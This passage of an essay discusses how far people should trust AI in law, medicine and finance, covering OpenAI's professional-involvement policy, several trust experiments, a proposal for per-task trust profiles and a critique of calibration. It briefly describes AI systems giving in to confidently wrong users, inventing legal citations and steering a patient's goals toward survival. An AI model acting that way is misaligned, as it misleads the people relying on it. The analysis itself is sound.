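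The policy does not stop the AI from answering such questions. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's note on the 2025 version, explains that users could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice and that the changes were essentially meant to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that Google and Anthropic also use legal-advice disclaimers to shift liability away from themselves.

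The rule has the advantage of being a simple calibration target. A start-up that wants to sell an AI tax lawyer knows that it needs a human tax lawyer. Licensed professionals also have training, and a regulator can discipline them. The rule is probably most useful where no sector regulator has acted.

However, a licence is only a rough guide to the stakes. Advice on hay fever and advice on chemotherapy may both require a medical licence, but an error in the chemotherapy advice does far more harm. Screening job applicants usually requires no licence, yet the EU treats it as high-risk. Licensing rules also vary between countries, so the same product might need a licensed professional in one country but not in another.

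The phrase "appropriate involvement" in OpenAI's policy leaves open how much the professional must check. It could mean reading every answer, reviewing a sample or approving the tool's design once. Under Utah's draft law, only reading every answer counts as meaningful review. OpenAI's policy also sets no minimum for how many errors the professional must catch, so a lawyer who skims a brief might satisfy it.

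The developer writes the rule but bears little of the loss when a professional misses an error. The rule may still be useful, but the developer has less reason to find out whether the professional's involvement catches errors.

### Trust in healthcare, finance and law

Experiments that compare sectors mostly test the public, who are affected by AI-assisted decisions. Ploug, Jørgensen and Holm (2026), in *Drivers of trust in AI across the domains of finance, law, and healthcare*, surveyed three representative samples of about 300 Danish adults, one for each field. The decisions were whether to grant a mortgage, whether someone was guilty of assault, and whether a primary care patient had skin cancer. Each person chose six times among three imaginary AI systems, picking the one they would trust most. The systems differed in six features, including precision and whether a professional was responsible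 for the final decision.

Professional responsibility mattered most in finance and law, and precision mattered most in healthcare. In all three fields, leaving out a wanted feature reduced trust more than including it increased trust. The researchers chose decisions that focus groups had considered about equally important, so differences in the stakes probably do not explain why priorities differed between fields. But they tested only one decision in each field, so the finding for law, which concerned a verdict of guilt, may not apply to a lawyer's search for precedents.

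The findings suggest that a more accurate AI might satisfy patients but not borrowers or defendants, who want someone to be accountable for the decision. This is useful for designing a service, but it doesn't show how much checking the AI needs. Borrowers could trust a mortgage model with a high error rate more than they should because a banker is accountable for its decisions.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) compared trust in written information on different subjects. Medical and wellness content had an average trust rating of 4.15, compared with 3.85 for finance and 3.84 for information about AI. The difference of 0.3 is about a third of a standard deviation, so people's ratings overlapped heavily. Even a small difference could be a problem, because people who trust medical information more may check it less, and medical errors can do the most harm. The position of a disclaimer made no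 statistically significant difference to how much it influenced people.

Comparing raw trust scores does not show which group is better calibrated, since the medical text might deserve more trust. Kneer and Loi (2025) address this in *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction* by comparing trust in an AI with trust in a human expert of equal ability. Across experiments with 1,276 people in five areas of use, about half the participants trusted the two equally, but the share varied considerably between areas. Equal ability may not justify equal reliance, however, because a human expert can be struck off or sued and may make different mistakes from the AI.

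Medicine is also too broad for a single target. A review of public attitudes, *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, found that people seem to accept AI more readily in dermatology and radiology than in surgery, where errors feel more serious.

Two experiments at Colorado State University tested how people react when they see AI checking an expert. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) reports the first, in which 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) then showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for blood clots and compared the results of the two experiments. The expert either worked without AI, asked an AI to check the work, or had an AI monitoring it automatically. Some experts made mistakes,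 but every mistake was corrected and the AI was never wrong.

When the expert had made mistakes, the average trust rating was 68 out of 100, compared with 79 when there were none. The researchers found no sign that this penalty differed between the two fields. Trust in the AI hardly changed, even when the AI had caught the mistakes. The fields did differ in how people rated the expert's expertise on a seven-point scale:

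| | Academic advising | Medical scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert without AI | 5.87 | 4.61 |
| Expert asks AI to check | 5.67 | 4.99 |
| AI checks automatically | 5.73 | 5.71 |

Automatic checking made the technician seem more expert but had no clear effect on how expert the adviser seemed. The difference in field may not be the only reason. The technician without AI consulted a reference book in front of the patient, which could have made the technician look less sure of the job, whereas the adviser without AI worked unaided.

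People trusted the technician less when they saw the checks catch a mistake, even though every scan ended well. This is the more important result for someone setting a target, because a clinic that judged its checks by patients' trust might prefer checks that patients never see or that rarely find anything.

### Trust profiles for each task

One alternative to a common target is to test each AI separately for each kind of work. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), of the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI, propose a profile with eight dimensions, including whether the AI's confidence matches its accuracy, whether it can tell a retrieved fact from its own inference, whether it gives in to a user who is confidently wrong, and whether it uses other software correctly.

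Testers would put the same problem to the AI in many forms, changing the wording, the order of the evidence or the apparent authority of the user. An AI that gave a sound legal answer to a neutral question but changed it when a senior partner objected would score badly on resistance to pressure. Varying the questions also makes it harder for a developer to train the AI just to pass the test.

The buyer would weigh the dimensions by sector. A hospital would care especially about whether the AI declines to answer when it should. A law firm would focus on whether citations are real, the jurisdiction is right and anything has been left out, and a bank would focus on up-to-date data and control over transactions. The buyer would then decide whether to approve the AI for the task, supervise it, restrict it or decline it. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin reject a single trust score because the same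 AI might be acceptable for brainstorming, marginal for reviewing scientific papers and unacceptable for sorting patients without supervision.

Each profile would record the model version, settings, tools and test date, and would have an expiry date. Testers would repeat the tests after updates. A separate system would check individual outputs as the AI worked, since even a good model can make mistakes.

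This deals with changing models better than a fixed number in a regulation would, and it ties trust to a particular function, as Lee and See recommended. The main practical objection is the expert time it requires. If a supplier's model does 20 kinds of task in five languages and changes four times a year, it needs 400 profiles a year. If each profile needs 300 answers that take an expert ten minutes each to mark, the total is 20,000 hours a year, or about 11 people working full time.

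The best reply is that organisations can share the work. A large supplier or a regulator could afford 11 experts, even though a legal aid office could not. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin want testers to reuse modules across sectors and publish their methods, but they warn that a test built for legal questions in English may not measure the same thing for medical questions in several languages.

A profile would also not fully determine the target, because it describes the AI but not how well its users check it or how much harm an error would do. Two hospitals whose AIs have identical profiles may therefore need different policies. 300 test answers are also far too few to show that an AI can read scans unchecked; in the example above, that would take about 30,000 clean reviews. Profiles could help a hospital reject a bad system or choose between two good ones, but they would rarely justify removing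 the check where the stakes are high.

The proposal also doesn't specify numerical weights or pass marks. Its defenders could reply that each sector should choose its own, and that writing them down would at least let others challenge them.

### Is trust the right thing to calibrate?

Some philosophers object to the word "trust" and say people only rely on AI. Justice Everywhere's *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* argues that a friend may keep a secret because they are trusted, but trusting a car doesn't make it less likely to break down. This objection has little effect on a target that specifies how far to rely on a system and how much to check it. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, similarly treats trust in AI as calibrated reliance, which depends on the information people have and the institutions around them.

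Benk and Sokol (2026) make a more serious objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the AI was well calibrated on distance, but with a storm coming, shelter and safe footing mattered more.

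Benk and Sokol argue that calibration suits "small-world" problems, in which the options, the possible outcomes and the goal are all known. Many real decisions are "large-world" problems, in which people do not know all the options or have not settled what they want. A cancer patient, for example, may have to choose between living longer and having fewer side effects. An AI could predict survival perfectly under each treatment and still steer the patient badly by presenting survival as the only thing that matters.

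The AI can also change the standard people judge it by. If the patient comes to care more about survival because the AI keeps reporting survival, its recommendation will look better by those new priorities. Measuring whether the patient accepted "correct" advice would miss this change. Benk and Sokol want AI to help people work out their goals and how to approach a decision, as well as which option to choose. Following an AI's advice is then one strategy, alongside applying a rule, taking small steps or waiting for more information.

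A better formal definition of calibration may not be enough. Guo and colleagues define appropriate reliance using statistical decision theory, but Benk and Sokol argue that this approach assumes people already know how much they value each outcome, which large-world problems leave open. The checking rule has the same limitation.

Much high-stakes work consists of small-world questions, such as whether a case exists or whether a scan shows a bleed, often because a regulator or profession designed it that way. IDx-DR answers one question about one disease, and EASA requires developers to define the conditions in which a model will work. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for such problems. A small-world check would have caught many of the worst failures in the courts, such as invented citations.

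The objection is strongest where AI helps frame the problem. A lawyer who relied appropriately on every citation in the Brooklyn brief would still have missed that the AI had based the argument on the wrong department's rulings. For this kind of work, a low error rate on individual answers is not enough. The lawyer also needs to decide what the question is before asking the AI.

Benk and Sokol's alternative is harder to enforce. They would judge a decision by whether its structure reflected the person's goals and whether the person chose a suitable strategy. They concede that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. A court or regulator would also need a way to tell a sound process from a poor but well-documented one, and Benk and Sokol do not provide one.
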